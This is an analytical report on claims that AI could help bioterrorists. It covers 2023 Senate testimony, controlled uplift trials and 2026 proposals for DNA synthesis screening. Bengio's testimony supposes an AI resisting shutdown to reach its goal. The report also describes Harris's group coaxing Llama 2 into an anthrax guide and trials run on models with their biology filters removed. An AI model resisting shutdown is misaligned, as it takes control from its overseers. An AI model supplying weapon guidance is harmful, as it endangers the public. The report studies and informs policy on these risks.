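He asked Congress to tighten control of the supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the finished models on companies' servers. He also asked it to require safety tests before companies release powerful new models, with biology among the top priorities, and to fund the science of testing.

Anthropic already did such tests, so a law would probably have cost it less than some of its rivals. But Amodei also wrote that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, and that this "may be a necessary outcome". A company that cared only about sales would be unlikely to volunteer that. More oddly, his list contains no measures aimed at biology itself, such as DNA synthesis screening, which would help against attackers whether or not they used AI.

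### What Bengio and Russell stressed

Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave more attention to loss of control. He described three ways AI could do great harm: people could use it as a weapon, it could cause harm by mistake, or it could resist being turned off because it has to keep running to reach its goal. His examples of deliberate harm included bioweapons, computer viruses and disinformation. He did not mention biology in his opening statement, and only the last of his twelve additional ideas for rules was about biotechnology companies.

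Bengio cited the MIT classroom exercise as a case of non-experts coaxing GPT-4 into giving "advice to design pandemic-grade pathogens". That overstates the result, because the viruses the chatbots named already existed. He also described a more extreme future case, in which an autonomous AI orders DNA online and hires people who may not realize they are helping to make a pathogen. He classed this as deliberate misuse. If an AI could do all that, the terrorist's own knowledge would no longer matter, and much of the dispute about how well chatbots teach beginners would be irrelevant.

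In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell wrote that his main subject for a decade had been the problem of control, or how people can forever keep power over machines that become more powerful than they are. His short passage on biosecurity relies on the toxic-molecule experiment of 2022 and the MIT exercise.

Russell misquoted the toxic-molecule paper, probably by accident. An ellipsis in his quotation joins two separate statements, so the researchers seem to say that all forty thousand molecules "were predicted to be more toxic" than known chemical weapons. They wrote this only about the new molecules, and the forty thousand also included VX, a known chemical weapon. Russell did keep the word "predicted".

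Russell proposed that the government force companies to withdraw systems that break basic rules, with violations ranging "from defaming real individuals to helping terrorists build biological weapons". This remedy did not depend on a forecast. Before selling the system again, a company would have to show that the problem could never recur, which would give it a strong reason to understand its own product.

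This rule is good for defamation but weaker for pandemics, because a recall would come too late unless testers found the problem before a terrorist did. Nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers of people who have downloaded it. Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, said that many consumers ignore recalls even of ordinary products. Amodei supported recalls too, but as a backup in case prerelease tests missed something.

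### What the senators and reporters took up

Blumenthal repeated the biological warning in broader terms. In his opening remarks he told the witnesses that "a number of you" expected some of the most severe biological dangers in two years. Only Amodei had given a date, and he had written two to three years. Later Blumenthal said that superhuman AI made him think of a system that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own", whereas Amodei had warned about people misusing a tool. Amodei replied that truly autonomous systems were further off than the biological risks, but perhaps not by much.

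Blumenthal also asked whether the law should set qualifications for the people who test AI models. Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts, but he understood from Amodei that another company had given the same task to graduate students. Amodei agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise, but thought it more important that the tests could change as people learned which ones worked. Nobody at the hearing pointed out that experts can judge only whether a chatbot's answers are correct, not how much they help a beginner.

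The other senators who spoke did not mention biological weapons. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened text for ChatGPT. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, asked about fake political videos and telephone scams. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, asked about privacy and the livelihoods of musicians. Even Blumenthal's first question was about the 2024 election.

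Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) attributed the focus on biological attack to both parties. Senators from both parties did express alarm at the hearing, but the two Republicans were alarmed about powerful companies, China, workers and privacy.

Other reporters also led with weapons, as in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023). IBJ's headline, *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, attributes the warning to several people. But in the article's summary of the three witnesses' positions, only Amodei's is about bioweapons, which he feared "in as little as two years". Bengio's is about international cooperation, and Russell's is about how hard AI is to understand and control.

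News outlets also differed in how strongly they stated the claim. Fox News kept Amodei's uncertainty, reporting that AI "could be" a few years away from giving bad actors this ability. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Anthropic was warning that new AI tools "will fuel the proliferation of bioweapons". A subheading in TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI that could cause human* (2023), a version of the Reuters report, instead understates the claim. It has "Senator Dario Amodei" saying that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon, when he had said that it could already help with some steps.

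The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also repeated the forecast. Its *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* begins its quotations from Amodei with the sentence about AI filling in "all the missing pieces". It uses his spoken version, which has no condition about safeguards.

### Llama 2 and anthrax at the closed forum

The next well-known warning came from a nonprofit, the Center for Humane Technology. On September 13, 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held the first "AI Insight Forum", a closed-door meeting of senators and about two dozen technology leaders. The guests included Tristan Harris, the center's co-founder and executive director. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported the same day that Harris had warned about bad actors abusing open AI models. With Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, in the room, he reportedly said that his organization had coaxed the company's Llama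 2 model into describing how to make dangerous biological compounds.

Most of what is publicly known about the exchange comes from people who attended. Two senators and another person familiar with the meeting told reporters that Harris had described a detailed guide from Llama 2 to making anthrax as a weapon. According to the senators, Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris answered that these guides do not come up on YouTube, and that Llama 2's was more detailed anyway.

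In a later account, Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, Zuckerberg found the same information with a simple Google search and the audience burst out laughing. The article is a summary of a Politico report, and Benzinga produced it partly with AI software. It quotes an anonymous official who said the example "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". One of the two senators remembered the mood differently and described the exchange as one of the only moments that had caught people's attention.

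In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin discussed what it felt like to criticize Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg's prepared remarks do not mention anthrax. Harris certainly criticized the model, and several people agree that he brought up a biological weapon, but the laughter and the exact words of the reply are less certain.

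If Harris described the test accurately, determined users could get dangerous-sounding instructions out of Llama 2. People familiar with Meta told reporters they would expect this from any large language model without special restrictions. But a chatbot can write plausible instructions that don't work, and none of the accounts mentions a biologist checking Llama 2's.

Amodei's testimony seven weeks earlier is a reason to doubt that Llama 2's guide to anthrax was complete. Anthropic's study had found that the AI systems of the time could fill in the difficult steps only incompletely and unreliably, and Llama 2 was unlikely to do better than the best of them. If the guide was complete, the information was most likely already public, as Zuckerberg said. Even a correct guide to anthrax would be evidence about bioterrorism, not about pandemics.

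Zuckerberg was right to address uplift, but he showed at most that some information about anthrax is online. He knew what to look for, whereas a beginner has to piece instructions together from several places and work out which to trust. A chatbot can also answer a beginner's follow-up questions, the kind of help that worries Amodei most.

The two men could have settled the narrower question without making anything dangerous public by having a few biologists grade the chatbot's answer and the best search results in private, without knowing which was which. There is no sign that anyone suggested this, and one senator recalled that the meeting "moved right along" to the next speaker.

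### When open models become too dangerous

In *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) had defended open models on broader grounds. He argued that they let more people share in the benefits of AI, and that it is better for American companies to set the standard than for foreign ones. He also argued that open-source software is safer because more people can look for flaws and share the fixes. This is a good argument about ordinary software, whose users want the fixes, but a terrorist with a copy of Llama 2 would not install them.

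He added that Meta was not made up of "zealots" and would reconsider if AI systems came close to superintelligence. Amodei thought the danger would come much sooner. At the July hearing he had said that the open models released so far carried relatively limited risks, but that larger ones were heading down "a very dangerous path". He explained that a company can monitor how people use a model on its own servers, change the model, or cut off a user, but can do none of this once the weights are public.

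Amodei and Zuckerberg therefore agreed that the open models of 2023 were tolerable and that some future ones might not be, but they disagreed about when open release would become too dangerous. If Amodei was right that AI could give terrorists the missing knowledge within three years, a company that waited for superintelligence to restrict open release would act too late. Harris's example suggested that open models were already too dangerous, but his evidence was too thin to support that conclusion.

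### Who made the claim, and on what evidence

Four of the invited speakers at the July hearing and the September forum are on record warning about biological weapons, and only one of them came from a nonprofit that warns about technology.

| Speaker | Speaking for | Claim | Evidence | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | An AI company | AI could supply all the missing knowledge in two to three years | His company's unpublished study | Supply-chain security, compulsory tests, money for the science of testing |
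| Bengio | A university and a research institute | AI gives non-experts abilities that only experts had | Mainly earlier papers, including the classroom exercise | Licenses and audits, safety research, laboratories to develop countermeasures |
| Russell | A university | AI can spread knowledge about making toxins and pathogens | Toxic molecules, classroom exercise | Withdrawal of systems that give such help |
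| Harris | A nonprofit | Llama 2 explained how to make anthrax | His organization's own test | None in the attendees' accounts |

Bengio and Russell relied on published experiments, while Amodei and Harris relied on tests that outsiders could not check. None of the four presented a measurement of uplift, so senators who wanted to know how much AI added to the danger had to trust Amodei, whose study at least covered what people could not find on Google.

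The subject also came up before and after these four raised it. Amodei noted in his written testimony that Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had told the Senate about similar concerns in March 2023. The forums continued through the autumn, and the Senate AI Working Group counted more than 150 experts who took part. In October, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, brought five policy recommendations to the forum on innovation (*Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, 2023). Bengio returned in December for a session on risk and "doomsday scenarios" (*Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023).

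None of the witnesses in July was a biosecurity specialist. Congress heard from one that November, Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

In the same month, Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons". Whether she had Amodei's testimony in mind is unclear, since the idea was common in Washington by then. Her phrase suggests an AI that devises the weapon itself, which is closer to the risk from biological design tools. Amodei had described a more modest capability to the senators, an AI that fills in steps an attacker does not know.

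The same Senate subcommittee held another hearing on AI on September 17, 2024, this time with industry insiders. The witnesses included Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). OpenAI had published its biological tests of o1 that month, whereas in July 2023 senators had needed a private briefing to see a company's results on biology.

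## What controlled studies have found about AI help with biology

When Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that AI might supply all the missing knowledge for a biological attack in two to three years, the best-known public experiment was the MIT classroom exercise, which had no control group. Researchers have since run controlled trials. These test two premises of the bioterrorism argument: that lack of knowledge is a main obstacle for would-be attackers, and that AI can supply that knowledge. Amodei's three years ended in July 2026, so his forecast can also be checked.

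### Written plans and computer-based tests

The trials of early 2024 tested planning on paper. RAND had 45 people, with varying knowledge of biology and AI, plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a chatbot. OpenAI asked 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students to answer questions about creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither organization found a statistically significant benefit from AI. In OpenAI's study, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale and students scored 0.25 points higher, but both differences could have been due to chance.

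AI models then improved quickly on tests of knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting of SecureBio and colleagues published in 2025, asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a correct answer must pick out all the true ones. Guessing on a question with six statements gives about a 1 in 64 chance of being right. Virologists answering questions in their own specialties got 22.1 percent right, and the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 43.8 percent, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The model did better than 94 percent of the experts.

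Novices may not get such good answers from a model, so Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using the internet alone. Another 47 people, who could program, did longer computer tasks, usually one each, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

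Novices' accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and about three and a half times as high with it, at 17 percent, which is a large effect. The paper's headline figure, that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer.

On the virology test, novices with AI got 28 percent of the questions right and novices without it got 5 percent. Those with AI beat the virologists, but the virologists had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues gave the novices ample time. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so some novices must have rejected good advice or asked for it badly.

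AI did not help on one of the eight sets of tasks, in which both groups received the key scientific paper at the start. Mistakes in the setup also affected this set, but the result suggests that much of AI's value on the other sets came from finding the right information, an advantage that disappears once somebody has the right source.

### Two trials in laboratories

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a small pilot in which participants, unlike those discussed above, had to handle living cells. The ten participants were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience. They had about three days to make common bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only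 the internet.

If AI made no difference, luck would produce a gap that large in favor of the AI group about one time in four. The second attempts make the result harder to interpret. Four of the five people with AI had succeeded by then. The paper gives a total of three successes for the other group, but the successes it describes add up to two. Experts also helped people who got stuck.

The pilot was more useful for showing how people work with chatbots in a laboratory. An earlier version of the setup used a chatbot with vision and speech, which repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The later version gave better instructions, but they were so long that reading them slowed people down.

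Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and worked alone for four hours a day over eight weeks. Three core tasks modeled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that is harmless to people. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions.

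The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five people without it (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks. AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8 percent of people kept cells alive, compared with 55.3 percent in the group without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

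Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

### What the null result does not rule out

Only nine of the 153 people finished, so Hong and colleagues could not estimate AI's effect on completion precisely. The success rate with AI could plausibly have been anything from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Before the trial, they had assumed that 19 percent of people would finish without AI and 40 percent with it. At the success rate they saw without AI, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

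The trial is more informative about how many additional people succeed with AI. A standard 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. If the models had helped another 20 in every 100 novices complete the tasks, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly concludes that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect."

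Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They found that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the main result because they did the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, but it is a better guess than assuming AI had no effect.

Romero-Severson and colleagues had recommended choosing a task that almost nobody can do without AI, because otherwise AI has no room to improve the results. Active Site's trial shows the drawback of that advice. If almost nobody can do the task with AI either, a trial needs far more than 153 people to detect whether AI helps.

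The trial also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials, and the participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. But a real attacker could take longer than the trial's eight weeks.

### Where the novices went wrong

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND went back through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to check whether the novices knew what to do but lacked the manual skill to do it. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), suggests that the AI models were a large part of the problem.

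Before assembling any DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group were counted as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 then completed the DNA task, but difficulty with practical work doesn't explain all of the failures. Many of the 56 had requested several extra pieces and went on to use the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method.

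The success rate for the practical part could therefore be as high as 12 out of 29 (41 percent), rather than 12 out of 56 (21 percent). The higher figure probably overstates the whole group's ability, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, at least 27 people went wrong before manual skill could matter, on a kind of problem that a chatbot should be good at.

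Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. A new trial could well find more uplift. In November 2026, the researchers were still discussing such a trial as future work.

### Biologists with PhDs, and newer models

Companies have mostly tested written plans, and some of their more recent trials used experts instead of novices. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that biologists with PhDs did about twice as well on a written virus-reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial described in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those without it. The difference was statistically significant, but Anthropic judged none of the plans fully workable.

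These results matter because experts can spot bad advice and ask better questions. Experts also have less need for the basic knowledge that the usual bioterrorism scenario focuses on. A plan that scores well on paper still hasn't been tested against laboratory problems such as a contaminated sample or a dead cell culture.

One of the newest trials is among the least informative. The AI company Reflection asked novices to write plans for reconstructing a virus, using either its own model, Beam, or a Chinese model, Kimi K3. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the sample was small, that one result was an outlier and that the study was not statistically significant, yet it concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift". A trial this small and noisy cannot rule out uplift. The trial also compared two AI models with each other, so it was better suited to showing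 whether Beam was more dangerous than Kimi K3 than to showing what either adds beyond the internet.

### Why quizzes, plans and laboratory work give different answers

| Trial | Participants | Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Questions and computer tasks | About 17% correct | About 5% correct |
| Anthropic, 2026 | PhD-level biologists | Written plans | Scored 0.64 out of 1 | Scored 0.37 out of 1 |
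| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | A three-day laboratory procedure | 3 of 5 finished first time | 1 of 5 finished first time |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Three core laboratory tasks over eight weeks | 5.2% finished | 6.6% finished |

Part of the explanation is that specialists write the questions in a test like the Virology Capabilities Test, and they include the details that matter. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details those are or recognize a wrong answer. In Active Site's trial, 40 percent of the people given AI never uploaded a picture, although a picture can be the easiest way to show what has gone wrong.

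Test questions are also tidier than laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers. Everyday work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting results.

Laboratory projects also have many steps, and a person has to complete all of them. Suppose a project has three steps, and AI raises the chance of success on one of them from 55 to 69 percent, as it seemed to do for keeping cells alive. If the chance of success on each of the other two stays at 30 percent, the share of people who finish the project rises only from 5 to 6 percent. AI's help would be hard to see from the completion rate alone. Because the chances multiply, progress on the hardest step could raise the completion rate suddenly.

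Written plans fall somewhere in between. People have to combine many pieces of information to write one, but a mistake that could end a laboratory project loses the writer only a few points.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Before any large laboratory trial had taken place, Peppin and colleagues argued that finding information is only an early step toward an attack, which also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. They said nobody had studied how chatbots affect the later steps, and concluded that access to information through the chatbots of the time "does not meaningfully increase the risk" of an attack. Olvera makes a related argument in *Tacit Knowledge*, that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors and not from reading.

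Peppin and colleagues were right to complain about the missing research, but their conclusion was too strong, because a few small studies without significant results cannot show that there is no effect. Some of the team also had a stake in the question because they worked for Cohere and Mistral, which develop AI models.

Writing for RAND in December 2025, Brent and McKelvey argued that AI models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons". They questioned three models from 2024 about producing live poliovirus and judged the guidance accurate. They also cited a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb, as evidence that a determined person can manage difficult technical work.

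The bomb maker is a weak example, because one success is little evidence of how many people try and fail, and chemicals do not have to be kept alive. The poliovirus conversations are better evidence of what the models knew. But Brent and McKelvey could tell whether an answer was right, while many of Active Site's novices ended up using the wrong pieces of DNA even though they had newer models. The transcripts therefore support Brent and McKelvey's claim that manual skill is not the only barrier, but count against their claim that models could already guide people past the other barriers.

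"Tacit knowledge" covers several skills that are more useful to consider separately. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (SecureBio, 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

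The claim that basic skills are learnable seems to be right. More than half of the participants who had only the internet kept cells alive, which researchers had expected to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. But very few participants completed all three core tasks, so it is less clear that basic skills are enough.

AI is not yet a good substitute for an expert's judgment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria. A one-sentence hint could often bring out relevant knowledge that the agents had not used, but a novice would not know what hint to give.

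### How forecasters changed their estimates

Most experts had expected AI to help more in Active Site's trial. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts ("superforecasters"), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median predictions:

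| | Would finish with AI | Would finish with the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists were furthest off, though there were only 17 of them. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. If so, the experts who know the science best may be underestimating the obstacles when they warn that novices could make a virus.

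The institute also asked the forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. The question covers laboratory accidents as well as terrorism. After 65 of the forecasters saw the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. This response seems sensible, since the results came from one trial of models that were already being replaced.

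If a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7 percent. But they expected only 7 percent of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11 percent in 2030. These predictions may be too low, since AI has improved on biology tests faster than most forecasters expected.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates what would happen if AI enabled another 10 percent of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone actor would rise from an estimated 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, which is equivalent to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The higher figure is very uncertain, with a range from 0.15 to 13 percent.

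In this model, the number of people able to make a virus rises about elevenfold but the risk rises only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti assumed that people with less training are less likely to try. Amodei assumes they are more likely to try. Active Site's results suggest that the AI models of mid-2025 did not provide an extra 10 percentage points, even on tasks easier than making influenza.

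### Why companies added safeguards without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than its earlier models. The company's trials with novices had shown notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, which contributed to the decision, according to Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI warned that year that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and it also strengthened its safeguards. Both companies acted because they could no longer rule out that a novice could use their models to make a weapon, though neither had shown that one could.

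Someone who helped run the Active Site trial explained in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, why waiting for proof would have been difficult. Companies could once point to tests on which their models did worse than experts, but once the models did better, those tests could no longer show that a model was safe. A laboratory trial takes many weeks, while a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four leading models came out during Active Site's trial.

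Safeguards also take months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to find a danger will be late. Adding safeguards early means that models refuse some harmless questions from scientists, but a delay could do far more harm. If a company thought there was a 10 percent chance that its model had reached Righetti's threshold, the expected harm without safeguards would be 1,200 deaths a year.

This is a good argument for precaution, but it does not show that the precautions work. Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6 percent of people with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards. But most used older models and only 11 percent used Claude Opus 4, so this provides little evidence about the stricter protections. METR's proposal to run large trials about twice a year, in parallel with releases, also depends on a company being able to tighten its safeguards afterwards, which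 it cannot do for an open-weight model.

### How Amodei's forecast turned out

Amodei's written testimony made four claims, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

1. Some steps require expert knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks. This was partly right. Novices with only the internet got 5 percent of the virology questions right, and even virologists got only 22 percent. But five people completed Active Site's core tasks without AI, so a determined beginner can find out more than Amodei implied.

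2. The AI systems of mid-2023 could fill in some of the missing steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". This was probably right. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 found gains too small to distinguish from luck, and much better models were still misleading novices two years later.

3. In two to three years, there would be a "substantial risk" of AI filling in all the missing pieces, unless somebody put safeguards in place. Amodei was right about the direction and roughly right about the speed. By early 2025, a model was beating nearly all virologists on questions about laboratory problems. But the models of summer 2025 did not supply all the missing pieces to the novices who used them. The models of summer 2026 might have, since they no longer make some of the same mistakes, but better answers to old questions are not a substitute for a new trial. Companies did add safeguards, so the absence of a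 known attack does not count against the forecast. The stronger version that Amodei gave aloud at the hearing claimed more than the evidence has shown.

4. This could give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale biological attack. The trials have not shown this. AI improved novices' answers and experts' plans, but in the largest laboratory trial it did not increase the number of novices who finished the work, and that work stopped well short of a weapon.

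## The 2026 open letters to Congress

On June 4, 2026, Amodei and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to make bioterrorism harder by passing a law to regulate companies that make DNA. The three years in Amodei's forecast would end seven weeks later. In September, a coalition of nonprofits asked the Senate for binding rules on AI companies and did not mention biology. In a December letter to the incoming Congress, Bill Gates warned of bioterrorism and asked for both better defenses and rules on AI companies.

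### What the June signatories asked for

Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Institute for Progress, organized the June letter. *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei urge Congress to guard against AI-enabled bioweapons* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the first as conservative-leaning and the second as nonpartisan. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2026), which advises Congress, counted 69 signatories that week, and many scientists have signed since.

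The signatories of the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) include people who had disagreed about AI and bioterrorism. Kevin Esvelt, who conceived the MIT classroom exercise and worked on the Llama study, signed it, as did Sayash Kapoor, who had criticized that study. Tristan Harris, Tom Inglesby and Jonas Sandbrink also signed, along with executives of DNA makers such as Twist Bioscience. Nobody signed on behalf of the Center for AI Safety or the Future of Life Institute.

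The signatories write that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures, but that the evidence about present threats is "genuinely mixed". They see a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". Their assessment fairly reflects the controlled trials and is much milder than what Amodei told the Senate in 2023. Fortune was less careful in its headline for Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, which described the chief executives as warning that AI "is making it too easy to design and create bioweapons".

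The signatories want a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, to check requests for dangerous sequences and confirm that customers are legitimate. They also want DNA suppliers to keep records so that investigators could trace a pathogen back to an order. They do not ask for any requirements on AI companies, such as tests, safeguards or limits on open-weight models.

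### How screening works

A laboratory that needs a particular piece of DNA can send the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Screening software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins before the company fills the order. If it finds a worrying match, a specialist asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The company can then ship the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

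Companies began screening voluntarily more than twenty years ago, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2002, scientists showed that they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA without starting from live virus. Four years later, a Guardian reporter embarrassed the industry with a story about buying a small piece of the smallpox genome, which scientists had helped choose to minimize the hazard.

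The main expense in screening DNA orders is the specialist who investigates the ones that software flags. If software flags one order in a thousand, a company with a million orders has a thousand to investigate, and nearly all of them will come from honest researchers. The price of DNA has fallen steeply, so the cost of these investigations takes up a growing share of what a company earns from an order.

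Screening DNA orders controls the physical step of an attack. A chatbot can tell someone what to order but cannot supply the DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) calls synthesis the "key chokepoint" because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. The check is the same whether the customer learned biology from a chatbot, a textbook or a doctorate, so lawmakers can vote on screening without first settling how much AI helps attackers.

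Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that people can produce dangerous pathogens in ways that DNA screening does not cover, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too. Mehta and Hopkins warn that screening against lists of known sequences could quickly become obsolete as AI helps people design new ones. Software would then have to judge what an unfamiliar sequence does, and a 2010 National Academies study found that nobody could yet predict from a sequence whether it would cause disease.

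In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect a similar return in the United States. That ratio must depend on a guess about how many attacks screening would prevent. Their claim that screening costs little is better supported, since many suppliers already pay for it.

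### Executive orders and an unpassed bill

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI brought DNA screening into AI policy. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the order called for agencies that fund life science research to make their grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. The White House turned this into a detailed framework in 2024. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, its first stage was due to take effect on April 26, 2025, and its second in October 2026.

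By April 2025, President Trump had withdrawn Biden's order. On May 5, he signed a new order that gave the White House 90 days to revise or replace the framework. It was also meant to extend screening to privately funded research. The deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement.

The new policy came out on November 5, 2026, 15 months late, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It is stronger than the framework it replaced. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test screening software, suppliers must keep records for at least eight years, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse jobs that approved software has not authorized. But the policy will not take full effect until October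 2027, a year later than the old framework would have, and NIST may not get the money it needs to do its part.

The policy also covers only people and organizations that receive federal research money, and a terrorist is unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers aren't required to treat all their other customers the same way, but Esvelt hopes they will, and the policy makes an attack harder mainly if they do.

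Only Congress can readily close this gap. On January 29, 2026, Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The bill would direct the secretary of commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). It would exempt clearly harmless products.

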